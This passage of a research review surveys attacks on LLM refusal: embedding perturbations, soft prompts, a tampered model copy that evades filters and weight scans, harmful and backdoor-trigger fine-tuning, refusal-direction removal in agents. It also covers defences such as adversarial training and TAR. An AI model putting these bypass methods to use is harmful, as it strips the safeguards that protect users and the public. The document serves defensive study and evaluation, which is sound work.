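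The researchers traced the fall to a small share of attention heads that make refusal less likely. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning answered about 32% and 31% of plainly harmful requests. Disabling about 3% of their attention heads reduced those rates to below 10%.

As a more practical repair, they fine-tuned these two models on the examples where the score fell furthest:

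gap = highest score during the reasoning − score just before the answer

An example whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 has a gap of 0.7 and takes priority over one that falls from 0.9 to 0.8. After training on 700 examples selected this way from about 40,000, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell to 5.0% and 3.0%. Training on the full collection reduced the rate to 2.5% and 1.0%, but lowered scores slightly more on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The main comparison did not include training on 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much the selection helped.

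The "refusal score" may measure harm instead of an intention to refuse, because all the refused examples in the probe's training data were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless. The plateau would then mean that the model keeps track of the harm as it reasons, and the fall would mean that this information fails to reach the last tokens before the answer. The loss of signal matters in either case, because disabling the heads changed the models' answers.

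Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, also conclude that training for reasoning suppresses safety behaviour without removing it. By training small additions to a few layers, they made four reasoning models safer without reducing their reasoning performance. Reblitz-Richardson found that GPT-OSS 20B bases its refusals on harm, but that its own reasoning can move it towards or away from refusing.

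### What "recognise" means here

All these studies infer recognition from a linear readout, such as a probe or a direction. An accurate readout shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Reblitz-Richardson's readout distinguished moral from neutral text with 100% accuracy at all 25 training stages examined in OLMo 3, including stages before the model had learned to refuse. If recognition means only that a probe can find the information, a model can recognise harm without any tendency to act on it.

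Prefilling is an extreme case because the prefilled words come after the request and so cannot change the activations at the request. Kwon found that a short agreeable opening made Qwen 2.5 1.5B answer 97 of 100 harmful requests, all of which it had refused without the opening. The harm score, computed from the activations at the request, averaged 0.975 out of 1 for the answered requests. Since the opening could not have changed this score, the score does not explain why the model complied.

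Kwon therefore tested whether the harm signal could influence the answer. Adding the harm direction to the activations during the prefilled answer raised the refusal rate on new requests to 42%, compared with 13% for a random direction of the same size. Copying in activations from the model's own refusals raised the rate to 74%. The harm signal can affect refusal, but it predicts whether a request is harmful much better than it controls refusal.

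A weak signal is also ambiguous. CodeAttack may prevent a model from recognising a request as harmful, or the model may represent harm in code differently, in which case a direction extracted from plain requests would miss it. Training Kwon's probe on a wider mix of harmful prompts made it more sensitive to unfamiliar phrasing, but also raised the share of XSTest's harmless questions that it flagged from 12% to 64%.

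*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, argues that a model that has lost its representation of harm needs more or better safety data, while one that has the representation but doesn't act on it needs a change in how it uses that information. Refusal rates look the same in both cases. The researchers tried to tell the two cases apart with a probe trained on other prompts, but withdrew the result as unreliable.

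A readout may also track the subject of a text instead of its harmfulness. To extract directions from answers, Chua and colleagues compared harmful text with ordinary text, such as bomb instructions with a list of books on Roman history. A model needs the information that separates these texts just to follow them, as with the probe in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Chowdhury and colleagues reduce this problem by using matched requests. The reply inversion task reduces it further, because changing the harm signal changes what the model says about harm. The evidence therefore supports the word "recognise" better for the harm signal at the end of a plain request than for the signal that returns during an answer.

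This matters for a detector such as Latent Guard only if it causes errors on the prompts that users actually send. It matters more for HARC, because training a model to refuse whenever a signal rises will cause over-refusal if the signal tracks the topic. The small Llama model's 3.5% over-refusal on XSTest suggests that its signal is more specific than that, but the increases on CoCoNot in the larger models make this less certain.

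## Altering the numbers that represent the input

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes its harm and refusal signals from these embeddings. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can skip the text and supply the embeddings directly. Researchers have used this access both to defeat refusal and to strengthen it.

### Inputs that no text can produce

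Someone typing a prompt can only choose tokens, and each token has one fixed embedding. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) puts the size of a vocabulary at around 100,000 tokens, so nearly all of the embedding space, which has thousands of dimensions, is empty. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with "bomb" at (3, 4) and "cake" at (9, 2). No text can produce (4, 4), but the network only does arithmetic on the numbers it receives, so it can process (4, 4) just as it processes (3, 4).

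Safety training uses text, so it corrects the model's behaviour only at the points that represent tokens. The model may well treat (4, 4) much like "bomb", but it was never trained to refuse at that point.

Embeddings are also easier to search than sequences of tokens. To improve an adversarial suffix, an attacker has to replace whole tokens and test the results. An embedding can change by any amount, so the attacker can use gradients to adjust many numbers slightly at once, which takes far less computation.

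### Optimised embeddings in four open models

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) left the request unchanged and added embeddings after it. They optimised these to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, so the attack exploits the same weakness as prefilling and adversarial suffixes. They tested it on 520 harmful requests and four open models with 7 billion parameters. Only two of these, Llama 2 and Vicuna, were chat models. The others were a Mistral base model and Llama Guard, a safety classifier.

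In one experiment, the researchers optimised separate embeddings for each request. In another, they optimised one set on a quarter of the requests and tested it on the rest. The table gives success rates, with ranges because they varied the number of added embeddings:

| Model | Own request, any success | Own request, first agreeable opening | Unseen requests, any success | Unseen requests, final version |
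|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89–100% | 54–69% | 99–100% | 67–90% |
| Vicuna | 98–99% | 93–94% | 98% | 84–86% |
| Mistral (base) | 99–100% | 93–98% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama Guard | 100% | 95–96% | 100% | 97–98% |

The "any success" columns count a request as broken if any of the up to 20 answers collected during the search was harmful. As with repeated sampling, an extra try can raise this figure but never lower it, although the tries here are not independent, because each version of the embeddings is adjusted from the one before. This higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can recognise a useful answer and discard the rest, while the lower figures better describe how reliably a given set of embeddings works.

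Taking the best of many answers also magnifies errors in judging. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. If such a test mislabeled 3% of harmless answers as harmful, it would mislabel at least one answer in 46% of sets of 20 harmless answers.

The test can also mistake a compliant answer for a refusal. The Mistral model never gave a successful answer to 12 of the requests, which is why it usually scored 97.7% rather than 100%. Eleven of these requests mention something illegal, and the twelfth asks how to do something "legally". The list probably treated such words as signs of refusal, so an answer that repeated the request would fail the test.

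An agreeable opening also does not guarantee a harmful answer. *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2024 attack and used classifiers to judge longer answers. The success rate on Llama 2 fell from nearly 100% to 74%, and the average over six chat models was 56.9%. The 2024 attack therefore works, but less often than its headline figures suggest.

### From refusal to harm to lost meaning

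Yuan and colleagues developed a different attack, which disturbs the embeddings of the words that make a request dangerous. In a preliminary study, they gave Llama 2 ten harmful requests and gradually increased the disturbance. At first the model refused. With a larger disturbance, it began to give harmful answers, mixed with answers that only described the topic. When the disturbance was larger still, it answered a different question or wrote nonsense.

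They then attacked six chat models with 150 harmful requests, and counted an answer as a success only if it was both harmful and relevant to the original request. The average success rate was 96.43%. The table also gives the rates when the models always wrote their most likely next token, and when the researchers first fine-tuned the models with 300 extra safety examples:

| Model | Random sampling | Most likely token only | After extra safety training |
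|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 87.0% | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 62.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.0% | 71.7% | 52.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.3% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 82.7% | 62.1% | 73.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.3% | 93.9% | 98.7% |
| Average | 96.4% | 77.7% | 77.2% |

The attack also used about 42 queries per request on average and stopped at the first success, so these figures count the best of many attempts. With random sampling, an undisturbed model might sometimes comply within 42 attempts too, and the comparison does not test this. The second column is better evidence because a model that always writes its most likely token gives the same answer to the same input every time, so only the disturbances can explain why its answers changed.

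Extra safety training helped Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 considerably but hardly affected Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt, did not help at all. It rarely altered the dangerous words, so the attack could usually proceed as before.

After a moderate disturbance, the model still understands the request but does not refuse it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an embedding has a malicious component, which triggers refusal, and a separate component that carries the rest of the meaning. A moderate disturbance would then push the first outside the range that safety training covers while leaving the second intact. This resembles the separation of harm and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues found deeper in the network.

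A simpler explanation needs only one component. Suppose that a word's embedding produces a "bomb" signal of 10, which weakens as the disturbance grows. If the model refuses when the signal is above 7 and understands the word when it is above 3, it will give a harmful answer between 3 and 7 and lose the word's meaning below 3. The rest of the request is undisturbed and may help the model work out what the damaged word means. Yuan and colleagues found the same three bands under every kind of disturbance they sampled, which fits this explanation at least as well as theirs. Under either explanation, the input must match familiar text more closely for the model to refuse a request than to understand it.

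The disturbance is hard to detect because it exists only while the model is running. Yuan and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a copy of a popular model with added code that alters the embeddings of specific harmful requests after the model has looked them up. A prompt filter receives ordinary text, and a scan of the weights shows the original values. Tests with harmless prompts reveal nothing wrong either, because the code doesn't change their embeddings. But the attacker has to prepare the disturbances in advance, so the altered copy misbehaves only on requests the attacker anticipated.

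### What these attacks can still measure

One objection is that anyone who can change a model's embeddings can usually retrain the model too, and retraining may work better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared nine attacks, including an embedding attack, on 21 open models and found that a form of retraining was typically the most severe. Embedding attacks therefore add little to what a determined attacker can already do with downloaded weights.

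Another objection is that a large enough disturbance changes the request itself. If the embedding for "bomb" moves all the way to "cake", a helpful answer is not a safety failure. Judging answers against the original request, as Yuan and colleagues did, mostly solves this problem. A subtler objection is that freely chosen embeddings might themselves contain the harmful content, so that the model only repeats what the attacker put in. This is hard to rule out when the attacker optimises embeddings for a single request, but much less plausible when one set of embeddings works on hundreds of unseen requests, because the set cannot contain all the answers.

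Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, use attacks of this kind to stress-test models. Testing with text gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, since nobody can try every prompt. The researchers trained a Llama 3 model in various ways to lose dangerous knowledge of biology, then attacked 65 of the resulting versions with five text attacks and six attacks on activations or weights. Versions that were more vulnerable to the embedding attack also tended to be more vulnerable to the best text attack.

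Text attacks can miss abilities that other attacks recover. Training had cut one version's score on a biology test from 0.70 to 0.26, about the level of guessing. The best text attack raised the score only to 0.28, while the best attack on the model's activations or weights raised it to 0.66. The knowledge was still largely there, or at least very easy to restore.

The number of attempts matters in such tests, as it does in attacks on refusal. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. When asked once, it answered 3.6% of 55 questions correctly. With optimised embeddings, it answered up to 30.9% correctly at least once in 100 attempts, close to the original Llama 2's 34.5% in a single attempt. But 100 attempts with random sampling and no attack reached 27.8%, so repetition explains most of the increase.

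### Training on disturbed embeddings

Developers can use embedding attacks to prepare a model for attacks through text. Adversarial training on text is slow because the software has to search for new jailbreaks as the model changes. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the jailbreaks with altered embeddings, which reduced the time per training step from 1,568 seconds to 3.2.

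At each step, the software finds the disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer h most likely, while keeping each token's embedding within a fixed distance ε of its normal value. It then trains the model to prefer a refusal r under that disturbance, by minimising

average of [−ln π(r | E(x) + δ) + ln π(h | E(x) + δ)] + average of [−ln π(y′ | x′)]

Here E(x) is the embeddings of the harmful request x. The last term preserves ordinary behaviour, as in recovery training. If a model refuses the undisturbed request with probability 0.99, the first term of ordinary refusal training is only 0.01, so training changes the model very little. If the worst disturbance lowers that probability to 0.3, the term rises to 1.2 and training has a larger error to correct.

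Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on text attacks absent from training. All five became more robust on average, although the rewording attack PAIR still often succeeded on Phi-3 and Mistral. A variant based on preference optimisation, similar to DPO, stopped every attack on Phi-3. When the researchers trained a Gemma model with this variant but without disturbances, it became no more robust, so the improvement depended on the disturbances and not merely on more practice at refusing.

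The evaluation used only 40 harmful requests. None of the 40 attempts succeeded, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The trained models had also learned to rely on a superficial cue, the style of the request. The harmful training requests were mostly blunt commands, and the models tended to refuse blunt commands, harmful or not, while accepting the same requests when they were phrased more politely. Training on disturbances protects against inputs close to the training requests, and a polite version of a request may not be close enough.

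#### Why protection might carry over to text

Replacing or adding tokens changes the numbers that reach the network, so a model that withstands all small changes to those numbers should withstand some changes of wording. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between how well models resisted embedding attacks during training and how well they resisted GCG suffixes afterwards. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only about four models, all versions of Gemma.

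Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical account. They study a simplified network that sees N worked examples of a numerical task and has to predict the answer to a new one. An attacker may change M of the examples, each by at most ρ. After training on disturbances of size ε, the network's expected error under attack is at most of the order

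(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σ values, called singular values, describe how strongly the embedding step stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If there are two, 1 and 2, the fraction is 17 without disturbances in training and 8.5 when ε is 1. Larger disturbances in training therefore lower the limit on the error.

The proof supports the intuition but does not establish it for language models. The simplified network's inputs are continuous numbers, so the proof does not cover the step from isolated tokens to the space between them. Lowering an upper limit on the error also does not necessarily lower the error itself.

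Fu and Wang provide more direct evidence. They applied the training method from Xhonneux and colleagues to six chat models and tried each attack five times on 100 harmful requests. They measured usefulness by win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
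| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Protection carried over to text in every model, but the models also became less useful. The Mistral model lost most of its usefulness, and only Qwen 2.5 lost less than 15 points.

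In Fu and Wang's theory, the limit is lowest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so they added a penalty on the spread of these values. Usefulness rose to 65.1% for Vicuna and 29.1% for Mistral, but fell further to 29.7% for Llama 3.1. The new version also gave the safety loss a fifth of its previous weight, which may explain the improvement instead. Changing the strength of the penalty made little difference, but it would probably have mattered more if the penalty were responsible.

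#### Disturbing reworded requests

*MixAT* (2025) addresses the problem of narrow neighbourhoods by applying disturbances to persuasive rewordings of harmful requests as well as to the originals. The next table compares training methods for Zephyr 7B. The evaluation tried each of 40 harmful requests in plain form and with six types of jailbreak. In the middle column, a request counts as broken if any of these attempts worked.

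| Training | Most successful single attack | At least one attack succeeded | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Reworded requests only | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Disturbed embeddings only | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Both combined | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

When the model was trained on disturbances alone, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 70% of them. Training on rewordings alone left the model vulnerable to suffix attacks. Training on both protected it far better than training on either alone, which suggests that the two cover different parts of the input space.

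The combined method still made Zephyr refuse about a quarter of XSTest's harmless questions. Llama 3 8B answered 40% of the harmless questions, down from 98%, so the usual trade-off between safety and over-refusal remained.

### Checking files and restoring tokens

Users can detect the tampered download that Yuan and colleagues describe in a more conventional way, by comparing the hashes of the downloaded files with those the developer published. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. The comparison has to include the program files, because this attack leaves the weights unchanged. Yuan and colleagues also recommend scanning for code that intercepts a model's internal numbers.

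These checks protect only people who want an unaltered model, and they cannot help if the developer published no trustworthy hashes.

As another defence, Yuan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, replacing each embedding with that of the nearest token before the network processes it. In the two-number example, (4, 4) would return to "bomb" at (3, 4), and the model would refuse as usual. This should remove any disturbance too small to bring the embedding closer to another token. But an attacker who controls the code could apply the disturbance after the correction.

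### Adjusting embeddings towards safe answers

Saglam and Kalogerias turned the attack into a defense by adjusting each prompt's embeddings to make the answer safer. Their software sends the model's first answer to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores it in 13 categories of harm. If the highest score is 0.1 or more, the software makes small random changes to the embeddings, measures how they affect the score, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers it. It then generates a new answer and repeats the process if necessary. The method does not change the model's weights or force a refusal.

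They tested five chat models with 1 to 20 billion parameters on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak:

| Model | Flagged answers before | Flagged answers after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5 4B | 126 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 |

On Llama 3.1, three rival defences left between 85 and 199 flagged answers. The adjustment usually took one or two rounds, but almost six on Gemma 3. Saglam and Kalogerias suspect that Gemma's safety training was too thin, or its embeddings too small, for a safe answer to lie nearby. Their method seems to amplify safe behaviour that a model already has.

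The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the same moderation service guided the adjustment and graded the result. The software kept adjusting the input until the service's score fell below 0.1, so an answer could remain flagged only if the software ran out of rounds. An independent judge might find harm that the service misses. The service also checked only the first 128 tokens of each answer, and models can turn harmful later than that. A provider could get zero flagged answers more simply by withholding any answer that the service flags. Adjusting the input would be better than withholding if it produced answers that were safe and still useful, but the main evaluation measured only harm.

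In every case, the token nearest to each adjusted embedding was still the original one. The vocabulary is so sparse that an embedding can move some way before another token becomes closer, and movements within that range were enough to change the answer. Defending against harmful adjustments by restoring the nearest token would therefore erase these safe ones too.

Saglam and Kalogerias also tried to reverse their method to make answers more harmful, without success. They take this as indirect evidence that safety training makes models resist attacks that require few resources and only slightly change the numbers representing an ordinary prompt. The attacks by Schwinn and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues show that this resistance has limits, though neither group had to keep the input so close to the original, and Schwinn and colleagues could also use gradients from inside the model. The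 reversed method used only the harm scores of finished answers, which barely change from one small disturbance to the next when a model refuses consistently. It may therefore have failed because it had too little information to guide its search.

The method delays the WildJailbreak requests that need adjusting by about 12 to 28 seconds on average. It also requires access to the input embeddings, which customers of closed services lack.

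## Fine-tuning and openly released weights

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples. Unlike an altered input, it changes the model permanently. Companies use it to teach a model a task or a style, but it can also stop the model from refusing harmful requests, often within a few training steps and sometimes without anyone intending it.

### Six training steps

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and tested it on other harmful requests as training went on:

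| Training steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

They measured the loss and the size of its gradient at each position in the training answers, and the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original at each position in the fine-tuned model's own answers. All three were much larger over the first few tokens than later.

This reverses what happens when a model learns to refuse, because the agreeable opening is now the unexpected part. If the aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001, the loss on that token is 6.9, ten times the loss on a later token with a probability of 0.5. Harmful answers on different subjects also tend to open alike, so their gradients from the opening tokens add up, while those from later tokens point in many directions.

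Training therefore changes the opening of an answer fastest. Little else has to change, because an aligned model often continues a harmful answer that someone else has begun. A hundred examples could hardly have taught the model how to answer so many other harmful requests, so it must already have contained most of the knowledge.

### Harmless data can weaken refusal too

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on three ordinary datasets. After training on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, it gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful requests. The rate was 15.4% after training on database queries and only 3.3% after training on school mathematics. Gemma 7B started at 1.8% and never rose above 2.9% after fine-tuning on the same datasets.

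Answers in such datasets start on the task at once, so they may teach a model to comply immediately. Qi and colleagues suggest that the early tokens are important here too. This does not explain why Gemma was hardly affected.

Newer models differ in the same way. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, made Qwen 2.5 much less safe but caused no obvious drop in Llama 3's safety. The researchers then removed the 20% of examples that seemed most likely to damage safety. This reduced harmful answers, but some of the resulting models were still much less safe than the originals. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data therefore needs to retest the model's refusals.

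Training on recovery examples, which teach a model to break off a harmful answer, gives some protection against fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that a model trained this way lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its safety, though in several cases less completely than it broke the original model's. Zhang and colleagues found with Gemma 2 that even harmless fine-tuning can undo most of the protection that recovery training gives against prefilling.

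### Holding the first five tokens in place

If fine-tuning removes refusal by changing the opening tokens, then preventing that change should preserve refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this with a different loss. For the token at position t in a training answer, let r be the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the aligned model:

rₜ = π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

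They minimised

average of the sum over t of −(2/βₜ) · ln σ(βₜ · ln rₜ)

where σ is the function used in DPO and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at each position. The gradient of this loss shows what β does. It is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for that token multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

At the start of training r is 1 and the weight is 1, so the model begins to learn exactly as usual. As a token becomes more likely than it was under the aligned model, its weight falls, and a larger β makes it fall faster:

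| Increase in the token's probability | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100 times | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

With β near 0, the method is ordinary fine-tuning. With a very large β, the loss on a token is almost zero once the token is at least as likely as it was under the aligned model, so making it more likely barely reduces the loss. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. With these settings, the probability of "Sure" can rise from 0.001 to 0.01, but further increases become progressively harder.

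The constraint limits the ratio, not the probability. An agreeable opening with a probability of 0.3 only has to triple to become dominant, and when β is 2, its weight at that point is still 0.2. The method should therefore work best on models that already refuse firmly.

The researchers compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on three kinds of harmful data and the three ordinary datasets. The "obedient persona" data taught the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to open its answers by agreeing. The "hidden trigger" data taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase, which was present in the test. The table gives the rate of harmful answers:

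| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Hidden trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| SAMSum summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

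The models still learned their new tasks. Llama 2's summarization score rose from 25.5 to 50.1 with the constraint and to 51.7 without it. The constraint had a larger effect on mathematics, where it reduced the share of correct answers from 41.7% to 37.4%.

The per-token measurements showed only that the opening changed most. This experiment is better evidence that the change in the opening removes refusal, because the attacks largely failed when the opening stayed in place and later tokens were nearly free to change. But training on harmful answers could still change those later tokens and make the model more willing to continue a harmful answer. The low rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone also prefilled the answer.

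The method suits a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, because the company chooses the loss and can add the constraint to every job. People who download a model choose the loss themselves, and someone who wants to remove refusal will use the ordinary one. Hossain and colleagues make the same point about all defences that act during or after fine-tuning. Only protection that developers build into the weights before release stays with a downloaded copy.

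### How easily open models lose their safeguards

So far, that built-in protection is weak. *TamperBench*, which Hossain and colleagues presented in August 2026, compares attacks on open-weight models, with each attack tuned separately to each model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and considered only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original MMLU-Pro score. The best attack on each of the 21 models produced a harm score above 0.74, even for the five models with extra defences.

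Without the limit on lost ability, one attack on Qwen3 8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model damaged this much may comply with every request but be of little use.

Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but greater size does not seem to help. In shorter tests with one form of harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-parameter version.

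Standard alignment also added little resistance. After the attacks, instruction-tuned Llama 3 models scored slightly higher for harm than their base models, mainly because they wrote better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the tuned models scored somewhat lower on average than the base models, but their worst scores were close to those of the base models.

Many people already use models whose refusal has been removed. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (October 2024) found 771 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names ended in "abliterated", the usual label for a model without its refusal direction. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that by November 2026 more than 9,000 models had the word in their names, and users had downloaded some of them millions of times. Both counts rely on names and may include several versions of the same model. Some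 users are safety researchers who need a model that won't refuse.

#### Agents without refusal

Removing refusal matters more when a model is an agent, meaning that it uses tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code, to carry out a task in several steps. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) suppressed the refusal direction in open models from four families with different architectures and tested them on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents.

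The change reduced the models' refusal rates from between 29% and 85% of the tasks, depending on the model family, to between 0% and 3%. The altered GPT-OSS 120B completed 73% of the harmful tasks. General knowledge, tool-use accuracy and knowledge of hazardous procedures stayed largely the same.

In three of the four families, the agents were also as resistant as before to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. Those models apparently resist injected instructions through something other than the refusal direction. This helps a person misusing an agent, because the agent obeys its user without becoming easier for others to hijack.

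The 29% figure also shows that one family accepted most harmful tasks before anyone altered it. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested how unmodified models respond to harmful tasks and published the results in December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), Arena took 735 requests about hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy from real conversations and gave each request to 15 open-weight models five times. The models worked as agents in an environment without internet access.

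On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax. When Arena counted every request that a model complied with at least once in five runs as a failure, the average rose to 28.8% and M3.1 Flash's rate to 68.3%. M3.1 Flash's rate would have been about 95% if its runs had been independent and every request equally likely to succeed. Some requests must therefore be much more likely to succeed than others, and repeating a request helps only with those.

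Models acting as agents complied in 26.9% of the runs they began by using a tool, but in only 2.1% of those they began by writing text. This resembles the influence of the first words of an answer, though it may only mean that a model already inclined to comply tends to start with a tool. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused after it had already taken an action. Such a refusal may come too late, because the action can do harm that later text can't undo.

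#### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer who expects users to remove refusal can instead measure what the model could do without it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI for the GPT-OSS models. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. They gave it a web browser and used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on hacking competitions.

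The resulting model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model then available only as a service, which was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The study assumes that refusal gives no protection, and the later results on agents support this assumption. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because it compares GPT-OSS only with the models and risk level of 2025 and gives only a lower bound on the model's abilities. Outsiders may later find better training data or tools, and OpenAI can't recall the weights if they do.

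### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make refusal last by simulating the attack during training. The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. If θ is the model's weights, TAR minimises

λ₁ · average over attacks of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_ability(θ)

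At each training step, the software copies the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would. It measures how unsafe the copy has become, then changes the original so that the next attack will achieve less. The second term in the training objective keeps the original useful. Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the result of a long attack would take too much computation, so the researchers treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

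The choice of safety loss mattered when TAR was used to keep a model from regaining dangerous knowledge. The first version rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss as high as possible. The model learned to make it very high during the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. This defence was shallow in that it covered only the start of the attack, much as ordinary alignment covers mainly the start of an answer. A later version worked better by training the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over many tokens, which hindered the attacker throughout. For refusal, TAR used the DPO loss.

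Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and found that it withstood hundreds of steps, far more than earlier methods. Hossain and colleagues had less success with a Llama 3 8B model that the TAR team had released. Under attack, its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended model. But even before any attack, the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format accounted for 0.08 of the loss, and wrong answers for the rest.

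Hossain and colleagues also trained three models with seven defences, including TAR. None of the resulting models withstood the full range of attacks while keeping its abilities. Some of the defences helped against a much weaker attack, with fewer steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster, it lowered the harm score of Qwen3 8B under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore protect against a small amount of harmful data in an otherwise ordinary dataset, but not against someone determined to remove a model's refusals.

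TAR's design also assumes that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two attacks that need no training: removing the refusal direction and prefilling the answer. They tested TAR and SEAM, a defence that makes the gradients of harmful and harmless tasks point in opposite directions, so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities. The table shows success rates on one set of harmful requests for Llama 3.1 8B:

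| Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

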